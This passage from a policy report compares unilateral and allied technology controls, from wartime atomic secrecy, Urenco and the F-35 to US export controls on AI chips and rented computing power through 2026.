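The United States needed no foreign government's consent for any of these rules, but it was slow to remove them. The nuclear cut-off lasted nearly twelve years and the satellite rule fifteen, while the main limits on encryption remained for about nine years after PGP appeared. Eisenhower thought the McMahon Act was unreasonable towards allies, but he needed Congress to change it. A control that depends on a president's policy is easier to abandon, as the reversals over Nvidia's H20 chip showed. A single state can therefore make a lasting commitment by putting a control into law, but it risks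 keeping the control after it has stopped working.

How soon a control failed depended on how hard the technology was to reproduce. Anyone could copy PGP immediately, but European companies needed several years to replace American satellite parts, and Britain tested its first nuclear weapon almost six years after deciding to build one.

Sometimes an older or weaker product was good enough. In the 1990s the United States restricted computers above a certain speed, hoping to keep China two generations behind. Lewis explains that buyers could combine several slower chips, and that ordinary chips improved so quickly that the limit was soon out of date. Neither required a foreign supplier to break an agreement, and a group of states with the same speed limit would have faced the same problem.

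Allies also responded to being refused technology by building their own. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkish companies developed cheaper ones, and Turkey became a competitor. Woodward and Rogoyski see similar pressure on countries that lost access to American AI models in June 2026.

An ally that develops its own technology is most likely to help a rival when the technology is a commercial product, because the ally then needs customers. European manufacturers sold satellites to China, whereas Britain did not sell its bomb to the Soviet Union.

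One way the United States kept more control over commercial technology was to sell its use instead of the technology itself. It had allowed companies to export satellites that photograph the earth, but officials approved sales so cautiously that foreign producers took much of the market. Selling the pictures let the United States decide what each customer received. This worked only while its pictures were better than those from other countries' satellites, and foreign companies soon built small satellites whose pictures were good enough for many buyers.

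### Why failures are easier to find

These cases probably make unilateral controls look worse than they are. A company that loses a contract complains to its government, and a foreign competitor advertises its success. When a control works, there may be no event to report, and the people who know about it may have to keep it secret.

Suppose a government imposes twenty controls and ten fail. If researchers write about eight of the failures and two of the successes, the published failure rate will be 80 per cent, although the true rate is 50 per cent. For secret technologies, published cases could also understate the failure rate, because a government may hide a theft or never notice it.

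Lewis argues against export controls, and some of his examples have other possible explanations. He says tighter US rules in the 1980s drove American machine-tool makers out of business. But Japanese companies were already strong competitors, and Toshiba's sale to the Soviet Union shows that they could make very advanced machines.

The United States kept close control over its nuclear submarine designs but did not prevent other countries from developing the same capability. It shared its submarine propulsion technology with Britain from 1958 and with no other country until an agreement with Australia in 2021. The Soviet Union had its own nuclear submarine by 1958, and France and China followed in the 1970s.

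Controls on stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar, have a better record. The United States first flew its F-117 attack aircraft in 1981, and Congress later banned exports of the F-22 fighter even to close allies such as Japan. China did not fly a stealth fighter until 2011. Secrecy cannot explain all of this thirty-year lead, because such aircraft are also expensive and difficult to build.

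Even Lewis counts the controls on military jet engines as a success. He attributes this to their covering the know-how needed to make the parts as well as the finished products. A rival can take an engine apart and still not know how to make blades that survive the heat inside it. China's first stealth fighters flew with Russian engines, which suggests China had trouble making good enough engines itself.

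But British and French companies also make advanced military engines, and China could have tried to learn from them if their governments had allowed it. The clearest success on Lewis's list therefore depended partly on other governments' restraint.

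## Joint research and industrial programmes, from the atomic bomb to the F-35

Members of export-control groups coordinate what they sell, but they don't have to share their secrets with one another. Governments that develop a technology together have to share at least some secrets and rely on one another to guard them. Joint programmes therefore test the prediction that each additional government that holds a secret adds a risk of a leak.

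A joint programme can leak without the partnership being the cause, because national programmes leak too, and a partner left out might have developed the same technology alone and then let it leak. The partnership's responsibility depends on whether the leaker had access only because of it, and whether the rival could have learned the same things from someone else.

### The Quebec Agreement and the British Mission

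British and American scientists exchanged information about atomic bombs until the middle of 1942. Los Alamos Science (1983) recounts that Britain had doubts about merging the two projects. By the time Britain proposed closer cooperation that August, the US Army had taken over the American project, and the Americans probably no longer thought Britain had much to offer.

Roosevelt and Churchill settled the terms a year later in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or give information to a third party "except by mutual consent".

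The agreement also limited what the partners told each other. Members of the Combined Policy Committee (three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian) and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Other scientists could share their research with people working on the same part of the project. Sharing information about building and running large plants required special arrangements approved by the committee. British scientists never worked at Hanford, the American site that produced plutonium.

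The United States ran the main sites and paid most of the cost, so it could decide whom to admit. Despite its shared rules, the project was closer to what this report calls a state-led coalition than to a multilateral body.

The consent rule caused a dispute in November 1944. Hans von Halban, a physicist who had left Paris and joined the British programme, returned to France with British approval and told his former superior, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, about some of the work. Britain had older obligations to the French scientists. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, considered the visit a breach of the agreement.

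About two dozen members of the British Mission worked at Los Alamos, several in senior posts. Los Alamos National Laboratory names three who led research groups, including Otto Frisch, whose group studied how much uranium or plutonium a bomb would need. Opinions of the mission's value differ widely. *Crucial?* (2022) quotes one verdict that Britain's technical and engineering contribution was "practically nil", but notes that few members of the mission would have agreed. Hans Bethe, who headed the laboratory's theoretical division, called their help essential to the division's work.

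### Fuchs, who came through Britain, and Hall, who did not

Klaus Fuchs, the most damaging of the known spies, reached the American project through Britain. According to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), he first offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, about two years before he went to the United States. In New York he was one of three Britons with complete access to Columbia University's work on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium for bombs. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946.

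*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the US Congress, reports that the US Army had Britain's written assurance that Fuchs was trustworthy. The Army did not ask how Britain had checked him, because Britain was a sovereign country. It also reports that British officials had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports described Fuchs as a communist, but had been unable to confirm this. The Quebec Agreement had left security clearance to the agencies that ran the work.

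The committee concluded that the strains of a three-nation wartime partnership were probably the largest single cause of the security failures. It also gave other reasons: the Soviet Union was an ally, and the army was hunting German and Japanese agents as well as Soviet ones and had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly.

The committee's report did not mention Theodore Hall, an American physicist who contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944, while he was still in his teens and working at Los Alamos. He gave it information on implosion, the technique of squeezing plutonium with explosives until it detonates. American investigators learned about him in the early 1950s from decoded Soviet messages. They could not use the messages in court without revealing that they had broken the code, and Hall refused to confess. The public found out about him in the mid-1990s.

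Hall's case weakens the argument that the alliance was to blame. In 1951 the committee listed four people with access to atomic secrets whose knowledge had reached the Soviet Union. Three of them, Fuchs, Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo, had come through Britain. The fourth, David Greenglass, was an American army machinist at Los Alamos. Historians have since identified more Americans, including Hall and George Koval, who worked at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. The paper *Oscar Seborer* is about another, an engineer at Los Alamos. With them included, Americans outnumber the people who came through Britain.

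Relative to its size, the British group still looks riskier. One of about two dozen Britons at Los Alamos was a spy, compared with at least three of several thousand Americans. But most of those Americans knew little worth stealing. The committee estimated that only a few hundred of the roughly 200,000 people in the wartime effort could have given away major secrets. The senior scientists Britain sent were in that small group. The British rate is also very uncertain because it is based on one spy.

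American security was no better at finding the spies who mattered most. Groves's officers listened to telephone calls and read letters, but Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that they caught no spies at Los Alamos. They did stop some spying attempts at laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago. OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept every spy out of the project, given how many Americans sympathised with communism.

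### How much time the Soviet Union saved

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, using almost the same design as the first American one. Estimates of how much time its spies saved range from none to several years.

| Who made the estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1951 | At least 18 months |
| Georgii Flerov, a Soviet bomb physicist | One or two years at most |
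| OSTI | Probably at least 12 to 18 months |
| David Holloway, historian | Two or three years |
| Michael Gordin, historian | Possibly none, but much less uncertainty |

The committee reached its figure by reasoning that if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American programme would have been at least 18 months further ahead by 1951. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) describes the interview in which Flerov gave his estimate. Flerov stressed that Soviet scientists still had to work everything out and make the reactors, plutonium and explosives themselves. He had reason to defend their achievement, and the committee had reason to emphasise the harm done by spies. Holloway thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence.

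Gordin's doubt arises because Soviet scientists spent time rechecking all the stolen material in case it was false. Hall's information helped by confirming what Fuchs had supplied. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* includes the view that espionage also made the bomb much cheaper by showing which approaches had failed.

None of these estimates separates what Fuchs passed on from what Hall did, so none measures the effect of the alliance. Without Fuchs, Soviet scientists would still have heard about implosion from Hall, though in less detail. Keeping Britain out of the project would also not have stopped all leaks from Britain. The first reports of a possible bomb had reached Moscow from London in September 1941, and Fuchs would have gone on reporting whatever Britain discovered by itself.

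The partnership may also have given the United States the bomb sooner. If British scientists brought the American bomb forward by six months, and Fuchs brought the Soviet one forward by nine months more than the Soviets' American spies would have, the partnership shortened the American lead by three months. If British help saved a year, the partnership lengthened the lead by three months. Nobody knows either figure, and in 1943 the two governments were more worried about Germany.

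The United States published some of the most useful information itself. Days after the bombing of Hiroshima, it released the Smyth Report, a long official account of the project, with Britain's reluctant agreement. Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems they would have to solve. The consent rule had worked as intended, but it could not protect information that both partners agreed to publish.

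### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany were equal partners in Urenco, each holding a third of the company. Under the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in 1970, they combined their work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed and can produce fuel for power stations or material for bombs. A committee of the three governments oversaw security and exports. It had to decide unanimously, so any one government could veto the release of the technology.

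Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, the Netherlands and Belgium, gained access to Urenco's centrifuge technology without the committee's permission. In May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. The Dutch authorities had cleared him only for less sensitive work, but within days he was visiting the enrichment plant at Almelo. India tested a nuclear device in May 1974, and in September Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister to offer his help. That autumn he spent 16 days at Almelo helping to translate West German centrifuge designs into Dutch.

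Frits Veerman, a photographer at FDO who shared an office with Khan, saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and warned his superiors. The firm later dismissed Veerman. In October 1975, after Khan asked suspicious questions at a trade fair, FDO moved him to other work. Khan left for Pakistan in December and did not return to his job. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If so, the failure was partly deliberate, at the request of a government outside Urenco.

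Pakistan had started its weapons programme in 1972 and was already trying to obtain plutonium. Khan gave it a second route by bringing centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, the names of companies that made the parts. A Dutch firm sold Pakistan thousands of steel tubes, and a factory in Britain sold it equipment for controlling the motors. Many of these parts were not yet on any control list. Pakistan could probably have assembled a weapon by the second half of the 1980s, and it tested several in May 1998.

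From 1987 Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and parts to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. In October 2003 American and European officials intercepted a ship carrying parts to Libya, and in February 2004 Khan confessed on Pakistani television. One leak had therefore helped four countries. Partners who share a secret may think mainly about the rival they fear most, but a thief can pass it on to other countries too.

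The immediate failure was Dutch, because FDO let Khan see material beyond his clearance and the Dutch authorities did not stop him in time. A purely national programme could have failed in the same way. The Netherlands had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s, so Khan might have joined a Dutch contractor and stolen Dutch designs even if Urenco had never existed.

Joint ownership increased what Khan could steal. Pakistan's first centrifuge, the P-1, followed a Dutch design. Its better successor, the P-2, followed a West German design that Khan had helped to translate. The West German documents were at Almelo because the partners were pooling their work. Otherwise, Khan would probably have had to find a job in West Germany to see them.

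Sharing designs increases the average loss even if no partner becomes more careless. Suppose each of three countries has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing every design it holds, independently of the others. If each holds only its own design, they will lose an average of 0.15 designs a year. If each holds all three, there is a 14 per cent chance each year that at least one country fails and exposes them all, so the average loss rises to 0.43.

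Urenco now lets other countries use its machines without learning how they work. Centrifuges of its design run in France and New Mexico under treaties that keep the technology in sealed units, which the host country's staff may not open. The arrangement limits the number of complete copies of the design while letting more countries produce fuel.

### Intelsat, which was meant to share

Intelsat, an international organisation that owned communications satellites, had the opposite aim. The United States wanted other countries to join its satellite system before the Soviet Union could offer them one. Intelsat began in 1964 with the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Some proposals for international AI projects use it as a model.

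Votes in Intelsat depended on expected use of the system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 per cent and could not fall below 50.5 per cent, so it could block any decision but could not make every decision alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes beyond the American share. For some of them, including budgets and launches, this requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members usually agreed unanimously.

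The United States was willing to share control because it expected its technical lead to shrink. It accepted temporary rules that favoured it for the first few years and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The permanent rules took effect in 1973 and capped its voting share at 40 per cent. COMSAT, the American company that had managed the satellites, had to hand over that role by 1979. A state that relies on its voting share to keep a technology from rivals could lose that protection in the same way, unless the founding agreement makes the restriction hard to change.

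The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) gave Intelsat the right to share inventions and technical data from its work with members and companies in their countries. They could use these without payment in the satellite system, or on reasonable terms for other purposes. Contractors kept ownership of their inventions. Any state in the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, could join Intelsat, even if it was a rival of the United States, and China joined in 1977. Members could remove a state that broke its obligations by a two-thirds vote, but being a rival of the United States was not a breach.

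The most sensitive technology stayed outside Intelsat. Governments built separate military satellites, and Forethought notes that American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from those programmes. Intelsat bought its satellites from companies and paid others to launch them, so its members did not need to learn how to build a rocket. Intelsat could be open with its members partly because one of them, the United States, kept its own export controls.

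Those controls failed in another way when a Chinese Long March 3B rocket carrying the satellite Intelsat 708 crashed seconds after launch on 15 February 1996. The American company Space Systems/Loral had built the satellite, and the US government had approved its launch in China. The crash killed at least six people, according to the official count, and scattered parts of the satellite over a hillside. Searchers never recovered two encryption devices. The US National Security Agency judged that their loss did not endanger other satellites.

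Insurers wanted independent experts to review China's explanation of the crash before they would insure another launch. Loral organised the review with engineers from several companies. The reviewers doubted the Chinese explanation and suggested looking elsewhere in the guidance system, where Chinese engineers later found a fault. Loral sent China a draft of the report without an American export licence. In 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the advice could help China make more reliable rockets and missiles. Scholars at Stanford University disputed much of the committee's wider report. Loral agreed to a $20 million settlement in 2002.

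Intelsat contributed to this transfer only by hiring the rocket, not through its rules on sharing. American companies gave the advice, under American law, after a launch that Washington had allowed. An American company could have launched its own satellite on the same rocket, and others had already bought Chinese launches.

### The F-35 and Turkey's removal

The F-35 fighter is a joint programme with a single state, the United States, in charge. The American company Lockheed Martin leads the work, and the US government decides who may receive the aircraft. Eight other countries joined in the early 2000s and paid towards development in three tiers. Britain, the only country in the first tier, paid about $2 billion. In the second, Italy paid about $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million. In the third, Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark and Canada each paid less than $200 million.

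Partners that contributed more gained more influence over the F-35's design and more staff in the programme office, but they could not veto American exports or obtain the most sensitive secrets. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner would receive the aircraft's source code, the human-readable version of its software. Even Britain could make only limited changes without American help.

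Turkey planned to buy about 100 F-35s, and its companies made more than 900 parts for the programme. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. American officials feared that the system's radar could record how the F-35 appeared in flight, and that Russian technicians might then get the data. The first S-400 components reached Turkey on 12 July 2019. Five days later, the White House announced Turkey's removal from the programme.

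The United States could remove Turkey from the F-35 programme quickly because it controlled the deliveries. It had already stopped training Turkish pilots, and the aircraft built for Turkey were still in the United States. Replacing Turkish suppliers took longer. The Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million on new ones, and some Turkish companies continued making parts for more than a year. Turkish engineers also kept what they had learned, although dividing the aircraft into thousands of parts limited how much engineers at any one factory knew.

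US law now forbids transferring F-35s to Turkey while it has the S-400. In December 2025 Turkey was still outside the programme, although the American ambassador said that talks about its return were going well. Turkey has meanwhile developed its own fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in February 2024. Exclusion encouraged Turkey to find a substitute, but the Kaan still depends on American-designed engines.

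Hackers reportedly stole F-35 data through both American and foreign companies. In 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had copied several terabytes of data from the programme's contractors. Former officials said the attacks appeared to come from China. The most sensitive information was on computers without an internet connection. In 2016 the Chinese businessman Su Bin pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal military aircraft data, including material on the F-35, from American companies.

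The same year, an intruder stole about 30 gigabytes of data from an Australian subcontractor with some 50 employees. The files included F-35 data that were unclassified but subject to American arms-export rules. One person ran the firm's computer systems, and some accounts still had default passwords. This case best supports the claim that foreign partners made the programme easier to attack. But American programmes also depend on small suppliers, and an American firm with the same weaknesses would have been no safer.

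China has since built stealth fighters that resemble the F-35, including one that first flew in 2012. The resemblance does not show how much the stolen files helped, because aircraft with the same purpose often have similar shapes. Drawings alone would not have solved China's difficulties with engines either. Public evidence does not show how much of China's progress came from American leaks, leaks from other countries or its own research.

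Shared production can also prevent a member from refusing a particular customer. In September 2024 Britain suspended some arms exports to Israel but exempted F-35 parts that went into the common supply. Ministers said they could not withhold these parts from Israel alone without disrupting the whole programme. Israel is an American partner, not a rival, but the case shows how a joint supply chain can let whichever state controls the final deliveries decide who receives the parts.

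### Excluding a partner from Galileo and CERN

The European Union admitted China to Galileo, its satellite navigation system, under an agreement in October 2003. China promised €200 million and could take part in civilian development, but not in the encrypted service for governments. From 2007 the EU funded and controlled Galileo itself, leaving outside investors no role in its management, and it later kept Chinese companies out of security-sensitive contracts. China had already begun its own system, BeiDou, launching the first satellites in 2000. Exclusion from Galileo gave it another reason to finish BeiDou, which covered the whole world by 2020. The partnership may also have helped China's engineers. Reuters reported in 2013 that they had gained from working with Europeans and had bought atomic clocks, which are essential for accurate navigation, from a Swiss company that supplied Galileo.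 China might have been able to buy the clocks even if it had never joined.

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, ended cooperation with Russia on 30 November 2024. In March 2022 its member states had condemned the invasion of Ukraine and stopped new projects with Russian institutions, but they let the existing agreement run until it expired, 33 months after the invasion. About 500 scientists from Russian institutions lost access, though CERN kept its separate agreement with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN does no military research and publishes its results, so its members could stop Russian institutions from using its equipment and joining its experiments, but not from reading its findings. The case is therefore better evidence of how slowly a multilateral body may exclude a partner than of whether it can keep a secret.

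| Programme | Who had access | Who could refuse or remove a partner | What leaked or was at risk | Did sharing cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime atomic bomb | American, British and Canadian scientists, with limits by field | Either main partner could veto disclosure to others; the United States controlled its sites | Bomb designs and enrichment methods | Partly: Fuchs had access through Britain, but Hall and others were American |
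| Urenco | Three equal partners and their contractors | Each government had a veto over official transfers | Dutch and West German centrifuge designs | Dutch security failed; joint ownership exposed the German design too |
| Intelsat | All members, for technical information from its own work | The United States had a veto at first; later two-thirds of members could remove a state for a breach | Advice that may have improved Chinese rockets | No: American companies gave the advice outside Intelsat's sharing rules |
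| F-35 | Partners and suppliers, but no foreign access to source code | The United States | Design data; possible exposure to Turkey's Russian radar | Partly: foreign suppliers added targets, but American firms lost data too |
| Galileo | China had civilian access but no access to the encrypted service | The European Union | Possibly engineering knowledge and clock technology | Possibly, but China could also buy technology from suppliers |
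| CERN | Russian institutions until 2024; published results remain open | The member states | No known secret | No secret to protect; exclusion ended access to equipment and experiments |

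## AI chips and chipmaking machines since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. American companies designed nearly all of the best AI chips, so Washington could withhold those without other countries' agreement. But American companies shared the market for chipmaking machines with Dutch and Japanese competitors, so a ban on American machines alone would have sent many of the orders to them. The next four years therefore offer an unusually direct comparison between acting alone and acting with others. However, the partners acted under American pressure, so this is evidence about a state-led coalition.

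### The American rules of October 2022

The Dutch government has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, and no Chinese company is known to have bought one. The United States lobbied for the ban and needed only the Dutch government's agreement, because ASML has no competitor.

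Before October 2022, according to CSIS, the United States blocked sales of its best chips to customers openly tied to the Chinese military but let Chinese commercial firms buy them. Shell companies could then pass the chips on to the military. New rules that month extended the restrictions to every buyer in China, and to equipment for any Chinese factory making advanced chips, such as processors with features of 16 nanometres or less.

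Two provisions reached beyond American territory. The Foreign Direct Product Rule now covered advanced chips, including Nvidia processors manufactured in Taiwan. The United States also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping an advanced Chinese chip factory, even if the work involved no American goods. BIS argued that such help could support weapons of mass destruction, a view no ally shares.

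One weakness in the US chip controls came from the rules themselves rather than from allies. The rules identified a restricted chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia reduced that speed and went on selling to China. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later judged that the modified chips were "nearly comparable" for training AI models. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules after a year. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the update replaced the data-exchange test with a measure of a chip's processing power relative to its area, and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch chips sent through middlemen.

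### The wait for the Netherlands and Japan

The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan began enforcing its controls in July, nine months after the American rules, and the Netherlands began in September, eleven months after them.

Chinese companies stocked up before the bans took effect. China imported $2.9 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2022 and $5 billion in the same two months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data that CSIS cites. Most of the equipment came from the Netherlands and Japan. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, because Chinese companies were also building factories for older kinds of chips. But announcing a ban four to six months ahead gives every buyer a reason to order early.

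The allies also influenced the American rules. In October 2023, the United States added equipment to its list of restricted machines, apparently to match the Japanese and Dutch lists, according to Mondaq.

Important differences remained even after all three countries had controls. Kevin Wolf, who once ran export administration at the US Commerce Department, described three to the Senate in February 2023.

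- Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help advanced chip factories in China, for example by servicing machines, as long as the goods involved were not restricted.
- Neither country would block sales to named Chinese companies in the way the United States does with its Entity List, a trade blacklist.
- Neither would specifically control supplies to Chinese companies that were trying to build chipmaking machines of their own.

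Licensing policy also differed, because Japan did not adopt the United States' general presumption that it would refuse an application. That presumption meant that the US licence requirement amounted to a ban.

According to CSIS, a country that controls exports of listed goods may still be unable to stop its companies from making those goods abroad. In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of certain chipmaking chemicals sold to South Korea. Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea, which was legal because Japan had no counterpart to the US Foreign Direct Product Rule. A Dutch or Japanese company could in principle get around its government's controls on China in the same way.

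By 2024 Chinese chipmakers were buying more equipment than before the controls. A US congressional investigation found that they spent $38 billion that year with the world's five leading toolmakers, 66 per cent more than in 2022, and that the purchases broke no law. ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China* reports that, according to the committee, differences between American, Japanese and Dutch rules let foreign toolmakers sell to some Chinese firms that American toolmakers could not. ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, substantially increased their sales to companies on American blacklists while Washington tightened the rules for American firms, according to The Standard's *US report says European giant others sell to Chinese military linked companies*.

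*Selling the Forges of the Future*, the report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, also describes gaps in American controls. BIS put SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, on the Entity List in 2020, but under a permissive policy, and continued to license sales of American equipment to it. All three American toolmakers in the investigation had five restricted Chinese firms among their 30 largest customers between 2022 and 2024. The allies' weaker rules therefore explain only part of the $38 billion.

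### Retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

China had warned the Netherlands and Japan that it would respond. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls, Beijing announced that exporters would need licences to ship gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, to any country. A dispute two years later over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker, hurt Europe far more directly.

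Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. Its owner, the Chinese company Wingtech, had been on the US Entity List since December 2024. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by a listed one, and this "affiliates rule" covered Nexperia. The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to give itself the power to block decisions at the company, citing a risk that its technology and production would move to China.

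The Dutch government denied that it had acted for the United States. But court papers showed that American officials had told the Dutch government in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape the restrictions.

On 4 October China stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which finished about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Carmakers soon ran short, and Honda cut production in North America. Control over these chips gave China a chokepoint, even though they sell for a few cents each and are far less advanced than the technology in the main dispute.

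The United States and China eased the crisis as part of a wider trade truce after their presidents met in late October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the affiliates rule for a year, until 9 November 2026 unless extended. China began to allow exports of chips for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The Netherlands had taken much of the blame, but the larger powers negotiated the settlement. Its membership of the European Union had not protected the Netherlands from retaliation.

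The case is an imperfect example of a country being punished for joining export controls, since Beijing was responding to Dutch intervention in a Chinese-owned company. Still, allied governments can see from it what damage a more direct confrontation over ASML could do.

### Washington reverses itself

No ally could veto American policy on chips, but that policy changed direction several times between January 2025 and November 2026.

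The first change was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days, in January 2025. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with easier terms for some. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule placed 18 countries in a favoured first tier, ten of them members of the European Union. The other 17 EU members, including Poland, fell into a second tier with limits on how much computing power each country could import. The rule therefore divided the EU while Washington was seeking the bloc's cooperation elsewhere.

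Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It kept the older controls on China and warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaking American law. But it had nothing ready to replace the global system, and the replacement took eighteen months.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to loosen the controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was an older chip, but by the rules' measure of processing performance it was more than six times as powerful as the H20, Nvidia's earlier chip for China. BIS added the decision to its licensing policy in January 2026. Besides capping volume, the policy required an independent American laboratory to test each shipment and the seller to certify that the sales would not delay orders from customers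 in the United States. The chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so the government could also collect a 25 per cent tariff.

Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 272,000 processors to four Chinese companies. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them, although the Pentagon had listed it as a Chinese military company in January 2025. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three unnamed people, that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

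China then refused most of the chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries arrived only in August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, but the US agency BIS still had a default of refusing H200s for Chinese companies' sites in other countries.

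In November 2026 about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason. So Beijing's wish to be independent of American technology limited these sales in 2026 at least as much as Washington's controls did.

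### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. The October 2023 rules required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this included chips whose computing power was rented to such an entity. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became leading importers of American AI chips, and many of their new data centres served Chinese customers, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes.

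The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, has estimated that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

The remote-access rule of November 2026 was meant to stop this. Since 19 November, it has required a licence once a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

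DeepSeek has said that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. Those chips would total about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the threshold. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for a start-up or a university team but not for a large training run.

Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's work across connected sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers". A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of capacity from unconnected providers. That might be enough to run a finished model for its customers, but training a large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly, which would link the sites.

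The rule also covers indirect customers. A data centre may need a licence if it serves, say, a Singaporean firm that trains models for a Chinese one. Exporters must get evidence that the data centre has checked who owns its customers. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that a refusal to provide this evidence counts as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users are exempt.

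The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other countries that BIS considers high-risk applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. This gives local governments a commercial reason to resent a rule that depends on their help.

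BIS says the earlier wording always covered some rentals. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now interprets the 2023 phrase as applying when a Chinese company uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and tells companies that interpreted it more narrowly to report themselves. If that interpretation is right, BIS did not enforce a major part of its own rule for three years.

BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the new rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen a BIS rule written by anyone outside BIS. Other parts of the government had bypassed the agency responsible for export controls, much as allies sometimes bypass an obstructive member.

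### How many chips were smuggled

Smugglers hide their sales, so all estimates of diverted chips start from the cases that investigators and journalists have found. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That range is too wide to show whether enforcement was improving.

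Other figures are better documented but cover less. In July 2025 the Financial Times used contracts, company filings and interviews to trace at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia processors that had reached China in three months. If each chip cost $50,000 including its share of a server, that would be about 20,000 chips. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Both figures are minimums. Each prosecution covers only one group, and a rise in prosecutions could reflect either more smuggling or better policing.

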